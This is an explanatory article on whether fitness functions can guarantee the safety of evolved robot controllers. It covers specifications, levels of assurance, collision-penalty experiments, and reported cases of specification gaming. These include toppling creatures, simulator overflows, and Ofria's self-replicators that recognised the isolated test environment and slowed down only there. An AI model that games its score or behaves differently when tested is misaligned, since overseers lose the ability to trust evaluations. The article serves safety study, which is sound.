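# Can the safety of evolved robot controllers be guaranteed from their fitness functions?

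## Evolved controllers, fitness functions and what a guarantee would have to show

In evolutionary robotics, engineers produce part of a robot's design through repeated variation and selection instead of by hand. That part is usually the controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, though some researchers also evolve bodies. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) traces the field to a few groups working in California, Lausanne, Sussex and Italy in the early 1990s. Results since then include a walking gait for the first version of Sony's AIBO robot dog and controllers for a swarm of floating robots that carried out an environmental monitoring task outside the laboratory.

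To evolve a robot controller, an engineer writes a fitness function, a numerical score for how well a candidate controller performs, instead of specifying the robot's behavior directly. An algorithm then keeps and varies the candidates that score best. The resulting controller may work well without anybody knowing quite why. If such a robot is to share a room with people, somebody has to judge whether it is safe, and the fitness function may be the only explicit statement of what its designers wanted. How much evidence of safety a high score provides depends first on how the algorithm uses the score.

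### The evolutionary loop

For example, a small robot with two driven wheels and a ring of proximity sensors might operate in a walled square arena. Its designers want it to explore, so they score it on the distance it covers in one minute. Its controller is a neural network, a fixed arrangement of simple units with weighted connections between them. The weights determine how the robot's sensor readings set its motor speeds, and evolving the controller means searching for weights that score well.

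The review article *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes the loop that most of the field uses. It starts with a population of random candidates. Each has a genotype, the stored code that the algorithm manipulates, which for this robot is the list of weights. The computer builds the network from the list, connects it to the robot, runs the robot for a minute and records the distance. Most of the first generation will do badly. Some robots spin on the spot, some drive into a wall and stay there, and a few roll a metre or two before they get stuck. The algorithm then selects parents, favouring the better scorers. It makes children from them by recombination, which splices together the lists of two parents, and by mutation, which randomly changes some of the numbers. The computer tests the children in the same way, and the cycle repeats until the score passes some threshold or the budget runs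 out.

The selection step in this loop uses only the distance covered in each run. The algorithm therefore treats two candidates that covered the same distance the same way, whatever else happened during their one-minute runs.

The nearest real experiment is also one of the oldest. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller for Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared proximity sensors, in a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. They ran the whole process on the physical robot. Their fitness function was richer than distance alone:

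$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

Here $V$ is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their signed speeds, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot scores well if it moves fast, goes straight and keeps away from the walls. The population held 80 networks, and each controlled the robot for 24 seconds (80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds). With five seconds of random driving between networks, a generation took about 39 minutes. By around the 50th generation, the best networks drove full laps without touching the walls. Until then, the Khepera robot spent most of its time crashing into things, but at 70 grams it was light enough to survive the collisions.

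At that rate, 100 generations, or 8,000 networks, take 65 hours. Simulation is much faster. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2007) evolved networks for a simulated Khepera using an evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that perturbs a vector of real numbers. In each generation, 30 parents produced 150 children, and the best 30 children became the next parents. A run of 250 generations, which evaluated about 37,500 networks, took one to three hours.

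### Kinds of controller

The simplest network is feedforward. Signals pass in one direction from sensors to motors, so the same readings always produce the same motor speeds. A recurrent network feeds some of its values back in at the next time step, which gives it a form of memory. Medvet, Nadizar and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Machine Learning in Robotics* that memory helps in tasks such as navigation, where earlier perceptions matter.

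Khepera's network had recurrent connections between its two output units, so its motor speeds depended partly on what the robot had just been doing. A well-known hand-designed vehicle, which reacts only to its current sensor readings, stalls when two sensors on opposite sides read equally, because the commands to its motors fall towards zero together. Floreano and Mondada report that the best evolved networks never stalled in that situation, because of the feedback. But they also give the feedback as part of the reason they found the robot's behaviour difficult to control and predict. Anyone who checks a recurrent controller has to consider every internal state it might be in, as well as every sensor reading.

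Other controllers are easier to analyse. A finite-state automaton has a limited number of modes ("drive", "turn left", "back off") and rules for switching between them. Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, gives human readability as the main benefit of such automata, and a checker can in principle go through every mode and transition. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy that the robot runs through repeatedly. According to *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees* (2022), these trees are often more readable than either neural networks or hierarchical automata. Genetic programming can evolve the structure of a program or formula as well as its numbers, and a short formula for wheel speed can be analysed with ordinary algebra.

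*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), a study of spacecraft controllers that a search proposes together with their proofs, cites methods that verify neural controllers after training. Matteini's claim that nobody can test the properties of any but very small neural networks, and that the rest can only serve as black boxes, is therefore too strong today. Jain and colleagues also warn that an explicit formula does not by itself make a complex system easy to understand. The kind of controller strongly affects how much effort checking takes and how large a controller can be checked, but it is not the only factor.

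### Fitness function, specification and safety property

A specification is an explicit statement of what the robot must and must not do, written by its designers independently of the score. For the robot in the arena, it might require visiting every quarter of the floor within ten minutes, never touching anything, and stopping when someone presses the button. A safety property, such as "never touch anything", is a requirement that a stated bad event never happens.

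The difference from a fitness function is easiest to see in symbols. Let $D(c,s)$ be the distance that controller $c$ covers from starting state $s$. If the designers score each candidate on $n$ starts, its fitness is an average:

$$F(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} D(c,s_k)$$

Now let $g(c,s,t)$ be the gap between the robot's body and the nearest object at time $t$. The safety property is

$$g(c,s,t)>0 \quad \text{for every start } s \text{ in } S \text{ and every time } t \text{ up to } T$$

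where $S$ contains all the starts that the robot might face in use. The fitness is a quantity taken from a few runs. The safety property is a yes-or-no claim about all of them, and a single counterexample, one specific run in which the gap closes, is enough to refute it.

Suppose one evolved controller drives at a steady 0.20 metres per second and curves away from walls without touching them. It covers 12 metres in a minute. A second controller drives straight ahead at 0.25 metres per second until it hits a wall, then stays there for 1.5 seconds before turning away. In a minute it hits eight walls, losing 12 seconds, and covers 12 metres in the remaining 48 seconds. The two have the same fitness, so selection cannot favour the first, although only the first meets the safety property, at least in that minute. If the second controller turned away slightly faster, it would have the higher fitness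 and the algorithm would favour it.

A safety property alone doesn't require a robot to do its job, so a robot that never moves satisfies it by touching nothing. *MAGS* (2026) found this problem in robot programs that were written by AI agents rather than evolved. After the first version of a formal verification procedure was applied, all 20 programs passed independent checks for collisions and for leaving the permitted area, but none still did its job. Adding simple success conditions got 11 of them working again without losing any of the safety results. A specification therefore needs to state what the robot must do as well as what it must not do.

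### From a high score to a claim of safety

The inference "this controller scored highly, therefore it is safe" is not absurd. It needs five premises:

1. The score includes everything that matters for safety.
2. The measured score reflects all conditions of use.
3. A high score rules out the unsafe behaviour.
4. The simulation matches the robot.
5. The controller does not change afterwards.

Each of them can fail while the other four hold.

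Distance covered does not account for contact with walls. The controller that hits eight walls does the intended task but causes harm on the way, which is a negative side effect. If the designers had measured distance by counting wheel turns, a robot pushing against a wall with its wheels spinning would also have scored well, without exploring anything. That would be reward hacking, a high score without the intended task. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) describe a larger version of the problem in physical robots that reproduce, which they call maladaptation risk. Selection favours whatever does the task most effectively, so robots might start to dismantle houses for the stones. Matteini goes further and holds that an objective function never defines the task entirely, so better fitness does not imply better execution of the task.

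Designers could respond by adding terms to the fitness function, but the more terms it has, the more it imposes their own solution. Silva and colleagues report the view that sparser functions can yield more effective adaptation. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), an experiment with wheeled e-puck robots, scores only the time that the robots spend over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made the signal part of the objective. That is the right choice for a study of how communication arises, but it is a drawback for safety, because selection exerts no direct pressure on anything that the score omits.

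The premise about conditions of use concerns sampling. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* based each fitness value on ten runs from random starting positions, which is more thorough than the 24 seconds of testing that each Khepera network got. But a controller that avoids the walls in all ten runs may still drive into a corner from an eleventh position, or hit a chair leg or a dark object that reflects too little infrared light for the sensors to detect. Even a fitness function that measures the right quantity can miss a failure that does not occur during the evaluation runs.

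Suppose the designers now subtract half a metre from the score for each touch. The careful controller still scores 12, but so does a faster, rougher one that covers 14 metres with four touches. A high score therefore doesn't rule out contact, even when it happens during the scored runs, because extra distance can offset the penalty. A heavier penalty only changes how much extra distance offsets each touch. Floreano and Mondada saw a similar trade-off among their three factors, none of which could reach its maximum without lowering another. Designers can avoid the trade-off by discarding every candidate that touches anything. Any high scorer that remains has certainly kept clear of the walls in the scored runs, but that follows from the safety property they added to the selection rule, not from the distance score.

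Designers use simulation because evaluation on real hardware is slow and can be dangerous. Medvet and colleagues cite risks to the robot, its surroundings and the people running the experiment. But simulation introduces the reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. *Evolutionary Robotics* calls it well established that solutions from simulation most often do not work on the real robot, and adds that evolutionary algorithms are likely to exploit every inaccuracy of a simulator. This exploitation is the more serious problem for safety. If a simulated wall is a little too slippery, candidates that slide along it gain distance, and selection will favor them. The simulator's errors therefore influence which controller the designers end up with, as well as adding noise to its score.

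In the usual offline practice, evolution stops before release and the controller's weights stay fixed. A recurrent network's internal values still change as it runs, but it is the same controller in a different state. Silva and colleagues contrast this with online evolution, where the algorithm runs on the robots while they work. Evidence about the original controller is then weak evidence about its successors. Eiben and colleagues conclude that one has to assess the possible future paths of the process as well as the robots that exist now. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) formally requires a safety claim for an evolving population to cover every state that the permitted changes can reach.

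### Three grades of assurance

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a proof-based guarantee, a mathematical demonstration that a safety property holds in every case that a stated model covers. Such proofs often use induction. The prover names a set of safe states that contains the starting state and shows that every permitted step from inside the set ends inside it, so the system never leaves. For a wheeled robot, the set might be all combinations of position, heading and speed that leave enough room to turn. The Khepera robot, for example, read its sensors every 300 milliseconds, and its best networks reached 48 mm per second in open space. At that speed it travelled about 14 mm between readings, so the safe set would have to leave at least that much room in front of it.

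Such a proof does not use the score, so it no longer matters what the score contained or how it traded one goal against another. The conditions of use become an explicit set of states that anyone can inspect and dispute. The match between model and robot matters as much as before. Jain and colleagues explain that machine checking establishes a stated property of a stated model, and engineers still have to review whether the property and the model are the right ones. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that verification can become less reliable as a robot drifts away from the model used in the check. The absence of a proof is not evidence of danger, since a sound controller may have no proof of the particular form that the engineers looked for.

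A statistical guarantee is weaker and often easier to get. It bounds the probability of failure, with a stated confidence, for runs drawn from a stated scenario distribution, meaning the range of starting states, environments and disturbances together with their probabilities. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which evolves small networks with an evolution strategy, writes the bound in essentially this form:

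$$\Pr_{(s_0,w)\sim\rho}\big(J<\beta \ \text{ or } \ C>0\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The starting state $s_0$ and the disturbances $w$ come from the distribution $\rho$. $J$ is the performance in a run, $\beta$ is the least acceptable performance, and $C>0$ means that a hard safety constraint was violated. Performance, constraint and distribution are separate here, whereas a fitness score alone would combine them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use a related procedure in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. It improves the controller while enlarging the region of operation over which the statistical check succeeds, and returns both.

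A bound of this kind allows failures. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and the robot makes a thousand runs a day, it could collide once a day on average and still be within the bound. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot meets conditions outside $\rho$, or the same conditions in different proportions. If the runs took place in simulation, the guarantee applies only to the simulated robot.

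The weakest grade is a record of successful trials. Floreano and Mondada tested some of their best networks among objects of other shapes, colours and textures, in full sunlight, in other rooms and on other Khepera bodies with slightly different sensors. The robot touched nothing in any of these tests. These trials are better evidence than most scores because they used a physical robot in conditions that differed from those of evolution. But they don't establish the probability of a collision in a new room. To estimate that, Floreano and Mondada would have needed to define a range of rooms, objects and lighting, draw their tests from it at random, and report how many they ran.

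## Reported cases of evolved behaviour that met the score but not the intention

In 1994 Karl Sims published an experiment that evolved both the bodies of simulated creatures, made of jointed blocks, and the small neural networks that drove the joints. To get creatures that walked, he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports that he hoped for limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

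A creature can score well under this rule by falling over. When a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples about its base, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways. That averages half a metre per second over ten seconds, without the tower taking a step. A taller tower scores higher, so breeding from the fastest creatures favours height.

The fault lay in the score, which measured ground speed but not how the creature achieved it, so a tower could score well by falling over. The simulated physics was not to blame, since a real tower would fall in much the same way. Nobody wants a robot to fall over near people, so the premise that the score includes everything that matters for safety fails here.

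Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, which removed the potential energy of a tall stance. In a companion experiment, where pairs of creatures competed for a cube, he also made taller creatures start further away so that they could not reach the cube by toppling onto it.

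### A patched score that failed again

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. His score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

$$F_1=\max_t\, z_{\mathrm{cm}}(t)$$

According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that never moved, because the centre of gravity of a tower is high before anything happens. Krcah therefore changed the score. He took the block $b$ that was closest to the ground at the start and measured how high that block got:

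$$F_2=\max_t\, z_b(t)$$

A motionless tower now scores nothing, since its lowest block stays on the ground. But in the next experiments, some extremely tall creatures scored nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. The foot was block $b$, so the computer recorded an enormous jump.

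Both scores can be raised by growing taller, and the patch left that route open. A stricter measure would take the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment:

$$F_3=\max_t\, \min_j\, z_j(t)$$

The pole-vaulter gains little when jumping is scored by the height of the creature's lowest part, because its head is on or near the ground when its foot is high. Sims used this score, which was a sensible measure of jumping, but a bug in his collision code made the simulator produce false heights. Creatures that knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way shot into the air.

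### Faults in the simulator

Nick Cheney's team evolved the bodies of soft robots, which were made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that the bodies shrank to a few cells, which made the steps so large that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards, which added energy that no muscle had supplied. The robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step.

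Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment bears more directly on safety. He evolved control software for the gear that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure applied to the drums. A good program would stop the aircraft quickly while limiting the mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed the memory allotted to it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the aircraft and no stress on the pilot.

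Feldt's score penalised stress to protect the pilot, but the search still found programs that would have been disastrous on a real deck. The premise that fails here is that the simulation matches the machine. Adding safety terms to a fitness function is therefore not enough if the simulator can miscalculate them.

Such faults can remain in a simulator even after long use. A team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolution strategy to the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves after which the game stayed on its first level and kept awarding points. The highest known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers did not know of the bug after decades of play, though they had made a different version of the game.

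More recent reports come largely from related methods. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. In one, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy in 2018 to train a controller inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a video game. The network's errors were therefore part of the environment in which the controller had to succeed. A simulator of this kind has no hand-written physics code in which an engineer could look for those errors.

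Sumeet Batra's team trained a simulated humanoid with an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) with an evolutionary technique for collecting many different solutions. Such simulations usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The team removed that rule and searched for gaits with every possible share of foot contact, including none, which they had assumed was unreachable. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The height rule had been excluding a whole class of behaviour, which the researchers discovered only by removing it. There had been a similar surprise in 2015, when a purely evolutionary search for gaits without foot contact produced one in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

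Researchers who evolve wheeled robots still plan for simulator faults. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* verified each component of its rebuilt e-puck model before using it.

### Reward hacking and negative side effects

The toppling towers, the pole-vaulters and the braking programs are all cases of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the score is flawed from those where the score is reasonable but the simulation has a loophole. The experimenter has to change what the score rewards in the first case and fix the simulation in the second. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the score and the simulated world together define the task.

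Negative side effects are a separate problem from reward hacking. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) explains the difference using the example of an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. If the fitness function rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, it would be reward hacking for the robot to raise its score by making new messes and cleaning those, leaving the office no cleaner. It would be a negative side effect if the robot did clean the office but knocked over an expensive vase on the way because the fitness function had no penalty for breaking things.

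Gaming the score and causing side effects call for different checks. Checking whether the office is clean will catch a robot that makes its own messes, but may miss one that broke a vase while leaving the floor spotless. Catching the second robot requires looking for damage and knowing beforehand what counts as damage. A better description of the cleaning task can stop the mess-making, but preventing side effects the same way requires a list of everything else in the room that people care about. Lehman calls anticipating every such contingency often unrealistic, and at best tedious. A robot scored on the amount of dirt it picks up might also do both at once, by knocking over a plant to get at more dirt, which inflates the score and ruins the plant.

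Even if a fitness function penalises every unwanted behaviour, selection can act against one, such as breaking a vase, only after some candidate has done it. This does no harm in simulation, but it matters a good deal when evolution runs on physical robots.

### Patching and running again

The usual response to reward hacking is trial and error. As Lehman describes it, an intuitive fitness function leads to an undesirable result that makes sense only in hindsight. The experimenter then patches the function and evolves again, which may produce a different exploit. Krcah patched the fitness function after it produced the motionless towers, and the new version produced the pole-vaulters.

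If the behaviour looks right after a patch, the experimenter has learned only that the best candidates in that run no longer use the old trick. Other exploits may remain, and a larger population, a longer run or another random start might find them. The patch also changes which behaviours score well. Under Krcah's original score, a tower was already tall enough to score well and gained nothing by kicking its foot into the air, but the kick greatly increased its score under his revised version. A patch can therefore create an exploit as well as close one, and the record of earlier repairs applies only partly to the new score.

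Dharna and colleagues recount a similar sequence in reinforcement learning, where two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. At first the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away behind it for ever, since the playing area had no edge. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. Later the seekers rode on top of boxes to get over the hiders' defences, and the hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall at an angle that the physics engine handled badly. The pattern can therefore arise outside evolution, wherever a strong search optimises against a score and a simulator that people wrote.

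Discarding every candidate that breaks a rule can fail when the filter relies on a separate test, as an experiment by Charles Ofria shows. Ofria studied self-replicating programs, not robots, and wanted to prevent their replication rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

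Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. That helped, but replication rates still climbed. A program that performed the speed-increasing task only half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then use the task to replicate faster. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, during normal operation, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The comparable mistake with robots would be to screen controllers for collisions in a standard test room but measure their fitness somewhere else, because controllers that avoid collisions only in the test room would pass.

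Dharna and colleagues conclude that a newly designed objective should not be trusted even after extensive experimentation. Still, a score that has come through many varied runs without trouble deserves more confidence than an untried one. How much more depends on the number of runs and the range of conditions they covered, and neither can be determined from a history of patches.

### How far the cases generalise

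One case would refute the claim that a high score always brings the intended behaviour, and these accounts contain many. The accounts are first-hand, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked. The cases are good evidence that scores can leave out what matters and that a search can exploit a simulator's errors.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often evolved behaviour meets the score but not the intention. The organisers of the 2018 collection called for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred, so the rate can't be calculated. Striking results are also retold more often than dull ones. Sims's web page about his project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points visitors to a video with outtakes of unexpected cheating, and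 a creature that walked adequately at the first attempt is unlikely to have been included.

Other habits reduce the number of reported cases. Papers usually describe only the final successful experiment, and researchers tend to see an exploit as an embarrassment or a distraction from their question. Lehman adds that a failed fitness function looks like the experimenter's own failure, and that it usually occurs before the final set-up that is published. He suspects that the field underrates reward hacking as a result. Lehman and colleagues also think that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way in which evolution surprises practitioners. This is informed opinion, and they propose a survey to measure how often surprises occur. Until somebody has measured this, it is unclear how far the retelling of good stories exaggerates the frequency of such cases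 and how far silence about embarrassing ones hides it.

The collections are also probably biased towards blatant exploits, because they can contain only those that somebody noticed. Feldt grew suspicious because his programs were nearly perfect far too early, and Krcah because his jumpers had improved almost tenfold. An exploit that raised the score by five per cent and looked roughly like walking might go unnoticed.

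Even fewer cases of negative side effects have been published, and the reason Lehman gives has little to do with how safe the robots are. Simulated arenas in evolutionary robotics nearly always contain only what the task needs, such as walls, a light switch or tokens to collect. Richer worlds are harder to model, take more computation to simulate and rarely help with the research question. In a bare arena, side effects are "often impossible by definition", because the robot cannot damage itself or anything of value. When researchers transfer a controller to a physical robot, they often build the real arena to match the simulated one, run the test once and supervise it closely. If the robot still breaks something, they are unlikely to report it in a paper.

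A bare arena gives a controller almost no opportunity to do harm, so a clean record there is very little evidence of how it would behave in an office with vases, cables and people. Lehman suggests making research tasks less forgiving, for instance by adding deep holes and fragile, valuable objects to the mazes that evolved robots often navigate, so that experimenters could at least count the damage.

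## Experiments that change the fitness function and measure the behaviour

Anecdotes show that a fitness function can fail, but not how a particular change to it would affect the robots' behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to vary the fitness function, hold the rest of the experiment fixed and measure what the robots do. Most published studies instead use one function and report that robots evolved to perform the task. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys these studies and classifies their fitness functions by how much of the solution the designer built into them.

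### How much of the solution is in the score

Four of their seven classes matter most for safety. A behavioural function measures how the robot acts, not what it achieves. Floreano and Mondada's score for the Khepera robot is one, since it multiplies speed, straightness and clearance from walls. Gomi and Ide (1998) used a more elaborate one to evolve the gait of a real legged robot:

$$F=(\text{strides})\,(1-\text{overcurrent})\,(\text{balanced})\,(1-\text{bellytouch})$$

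The fitness terms measure completed leg cycles, commands that exceed the motors' electrical current limit, how level the body stays and how often it sinks low enough to scrape the floor. The overcurrent and scraping terms penalise strain on the hardware, so this score includes some safety requirements.

A functional incremental function changes in stages. Filliat and colleagues (1999) first selected a six-legged robot for walking, with a score that combined distance and leg activity. They then switched to

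$$F_2=d_{\text{collision}}$$

which is the distance the robot covers before it hits something. The first stage gives the second a population that can already walk.

A tailored function contains at least one term for how far the robot got with the task, often alongside behavioural terms. Hoffmann and Pfister (1996) evolved a robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, and scored it as follows:

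$$F=\begin{cases} t_c/t_{\max} & \text{if it collides at time } t_c\\[2pt] 1-d/d_0 & \text{if it does not collide}\end{cases}$$

Here $t_{\max}$ is the length of the trial, and $d_0$ and $d$ are the distances to the goal at the start and end. The function treats collisions as a separate case, but a robot that crashes nine tenths of the way through the trial scores 0.9, while one that avoids collisions and ends halfway to the goal scores 0.5. After 30 generations, the evolved controllers reached the goal without a collision in about half of the trials, though Nelson and colleagues think evolution may have stopped too early.

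An aggregate fitness function scores only the final outcome, such as the number of objects a gathering robot has in its nest when time runs out. Hornby and colleagues (2000) evolved controllers for a Sony AIBO to push a ball and scored them on $F=d_{\text{ball}}$, the distance between the ball's first and last positions.

The classification shows how a detailed fitness function constrains behaviour by building in the designer's own solution. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors fire at close range. The robots then evolve to turn in response to those sensors, which is the designer's theory of how to avoid obstacles. A robot could get the maximum score and still hit something its front sensors miss.

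Scoring only the outcome leaves the behaviour open but makes it hard for evolution to get started. Two experiments illustrate this with nearly the same task, in which a robot with a gripper had to find a peg and drop it outside the arena. Nolfi (1997) used a scoring procedure so intricate that only one overall strategy could evolve, and that strategy worked in over 90% of attempts, in simulation and on the real robot. Nakamura (2000) scored only how quickly the robot finished. A random network almost never finishes such a task by chance, so selection would at first have had no successes to favour. Nakamura therefore started the simulated robots with the peg already in the gripper, then with the peg just in front of it, and finally with the peg at random positions.

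Adding detail to a fitness function doesn't always help. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2000) compared four functions for a Khepera robot that had to push a box towards a light. The simplest function produced the best controllers. It scored the distance the box moved minus half the final gap between the box and the robot. The others rewarded step-by-step changes, sensor readings or wheel speeds. The study compared only pushing ability on one task, so it provides no evidence about collisions.

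An outcome-only score sometimes produces careful driving. Hoffmann and Montealegre (2001) scored a Lego robot only on the length of its path around a circuit with small obstacles, and after 20 generations the best controller drove without hitting them. A robot stuck against an obstacle adds nothing to its path, so avoiding collisions raised the score in that arena. The same score does not protect objects that the robot can knock aside without slowing down.

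### Penalising collisions

In 2015, Wahby and Hamann of the University of Paderborn tested what an explicit safety term achieves. In *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, they evolved neural networks to park a car-like Lego robot in a slot between two boxes. Parking suits the question because the robot has to get close to walls to do it. The robot had an ultrasonic distance sensor on each side, and its network chose forward, backward or stop and one of seven steering angles.

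Their score starts from an error $E$, which adds up everything wrong with an attempt:

$$E=\sum_t\big(P_{\text{align}}(t)+P_{\text{stop}}(t)\big)+S+P_{\text{bal}}+P_{\text{crash}},\qquad F=(E_{\max}-E)^2$$

$P_{\text{align}}$ grows when the robot strays from the wall on its right, and $P_{\text{stop}}$ applies whenever the motor stops. $S$ is a weighted sum of the final distances to the walls, and $P_{\text{bal}}$ applies if the robot ends off-centre in the slot. A crash adds $P_{\text{crash}}$ once and ends the attempt. In the simulations $E_{\max}$ was 6, so an attempt with an error of 2 scores 16. All else equal, a crash penalty of 0.4 lowers that score to 12.96, and a penalty of 3 lowers it to 1.

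The simulations used eight crash penalties between 0 and 3, with 50 independent runs for each penalty and 60 generations of 30 networks in each run. The 400 runs took about 37 days of computing. Collisions fell as the penalty rose. The fall was roughly linear up to a penalty of 1, and the best networks in that range still parked well. But a run in that range still had more than 400 collisions. Each attempt ends at its first crash, so more than a fifth of the run's 1,800 attempts ended in a crash.

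When the crash penalty was above 1, the scores of the best networks dropped. Wahby and Hamann conclude that strong protection makes good parking harder to evolve, which is plausible because cautious networks keep away from the place where they have to park. But the score includes the crash penalty, so a network that still crashed would have scored lower even if it drove exactly as before. The drop may therefore overstate how much worse the parking became.

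They then ran evolution on the physical robot, with ten runs of each task:

| Task | Crash penalty | Attempts per run | Average collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long slot, reversing in | 0.4 | 150 | 81 |
| Short slot, reversing in | 0.4 | 150 | 88 |
| Short slot, driving in forwards | 1 | 300 | 144 |

About half of all attempts ended in a collision. Wahby and Hamann consider this a good ratio, because only the fitness function discouraged crashes and every run began with random networks. The runs lasted just five or ten generations, so the penalty had little time to reduce collisions. No physical runs were done without a penalty, so the number of crashes the penalty prevented on the real robot is unknown.

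These counts measure damage done during evolution, not the safety of the network the engineers keep at the end. That network might be far safer than the average candidate. But every attempt at a task began from the same place, so even a record with no damage would cover only one starting position.

The other terms also affect how much a crash matters. The motor penalty is 0.2 for each time step of 0.06 seconds, so pausing for three steps adds a penalty of 0.6, more than the penalty for a crash at the 0.4 setting. A crash also ends the attempt, which prevents further penalties for pausing or straying.

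### Penalty, separate objective or hard constraint

One way to build safety into the search is to add a weighted penalty to the fitness function. Simões and Barone (2004) evolved controllers on six real robots. They gave 10 points for each second of forward movement and subtracted 10 for each collision while driving forwards, so a collision cancelled out one second of forward movement.

Designers can instead treat each goal as a separate objective. The algorithm then looks for the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Barlow and colleagues (2005) took a similar approach with a flight controller that had to find and circle a beacon. They scored closeness to the beacon, level flight and sharp turns separately instead of adding the scores together.

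A hard constraint rejects any candidate that breaks a rule, however well it performs otherwise. Trianni and Dorigo (2006) used something close to a hard constraint for a group of connected robots that had to cross ground with holes in it. If any robot fell into a hole, the whole group scored zero.

These three methods can select different controllers from the same candidates. Suppose the robot in the arena has four candidate controllers, each tested in the same set of runs:

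| Controller | Distance (m) | Touches | Score at 0.5 m per touch | Score at 1 m per touch | Score at 4 m per touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| Brisk | 15 | 1 | 14.5 | **14** | 11 |
| Rough | 18 | 5 | **15.5** | 13 | −2 |

With a penalty of half a metre per touch, the rough controller scores highest. The brisk one scores highest at 1 metre, and the careful one at 4 metres. The top-scoring controller changes at penalties of 0.75 and 3 metres per touch, which a designer could not know without seeing these candidates. Even at 4 metres, enough extra distance would still offset a touch.

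With distance and touches as separate objectives, the algorithm keeps the careful, brisk and rough controllers. It drops the parked one because the careful controller goes further with equally few touches. The designers then choose from the three, knowing how many more touches come with each extra metre. This method can also keep controllers that no penalty would pick. For example, a controller that covered 15.5 metres with three touches would be on the Pareto front, but it would beat the brisk controller only with a penalty below 0.25 metres per touch, and the rough one only with a penalty above 1.25.

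If no touches are allowed, both the parked and the careful controllers qualify, and the careful one scores higher because it travels farther. The distance score is essential because the constraint alone does not separate the two. Forcing the robot to move would not be enough. Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche (2009), in *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots*, point out that if the score only counts collisions, it is easier for a moving robot to circle in a safe spot than to learn to use its sensors near obstacles.

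The constraint has the clearest meaning of the three, but it can stall the search. If every random controller in the first generation touches something, the rule rejects them all and nothing is left to breed from. Designers could rank the failed controllers by how often they touch something until one passes, which amounts to using a penalty for the early generations.

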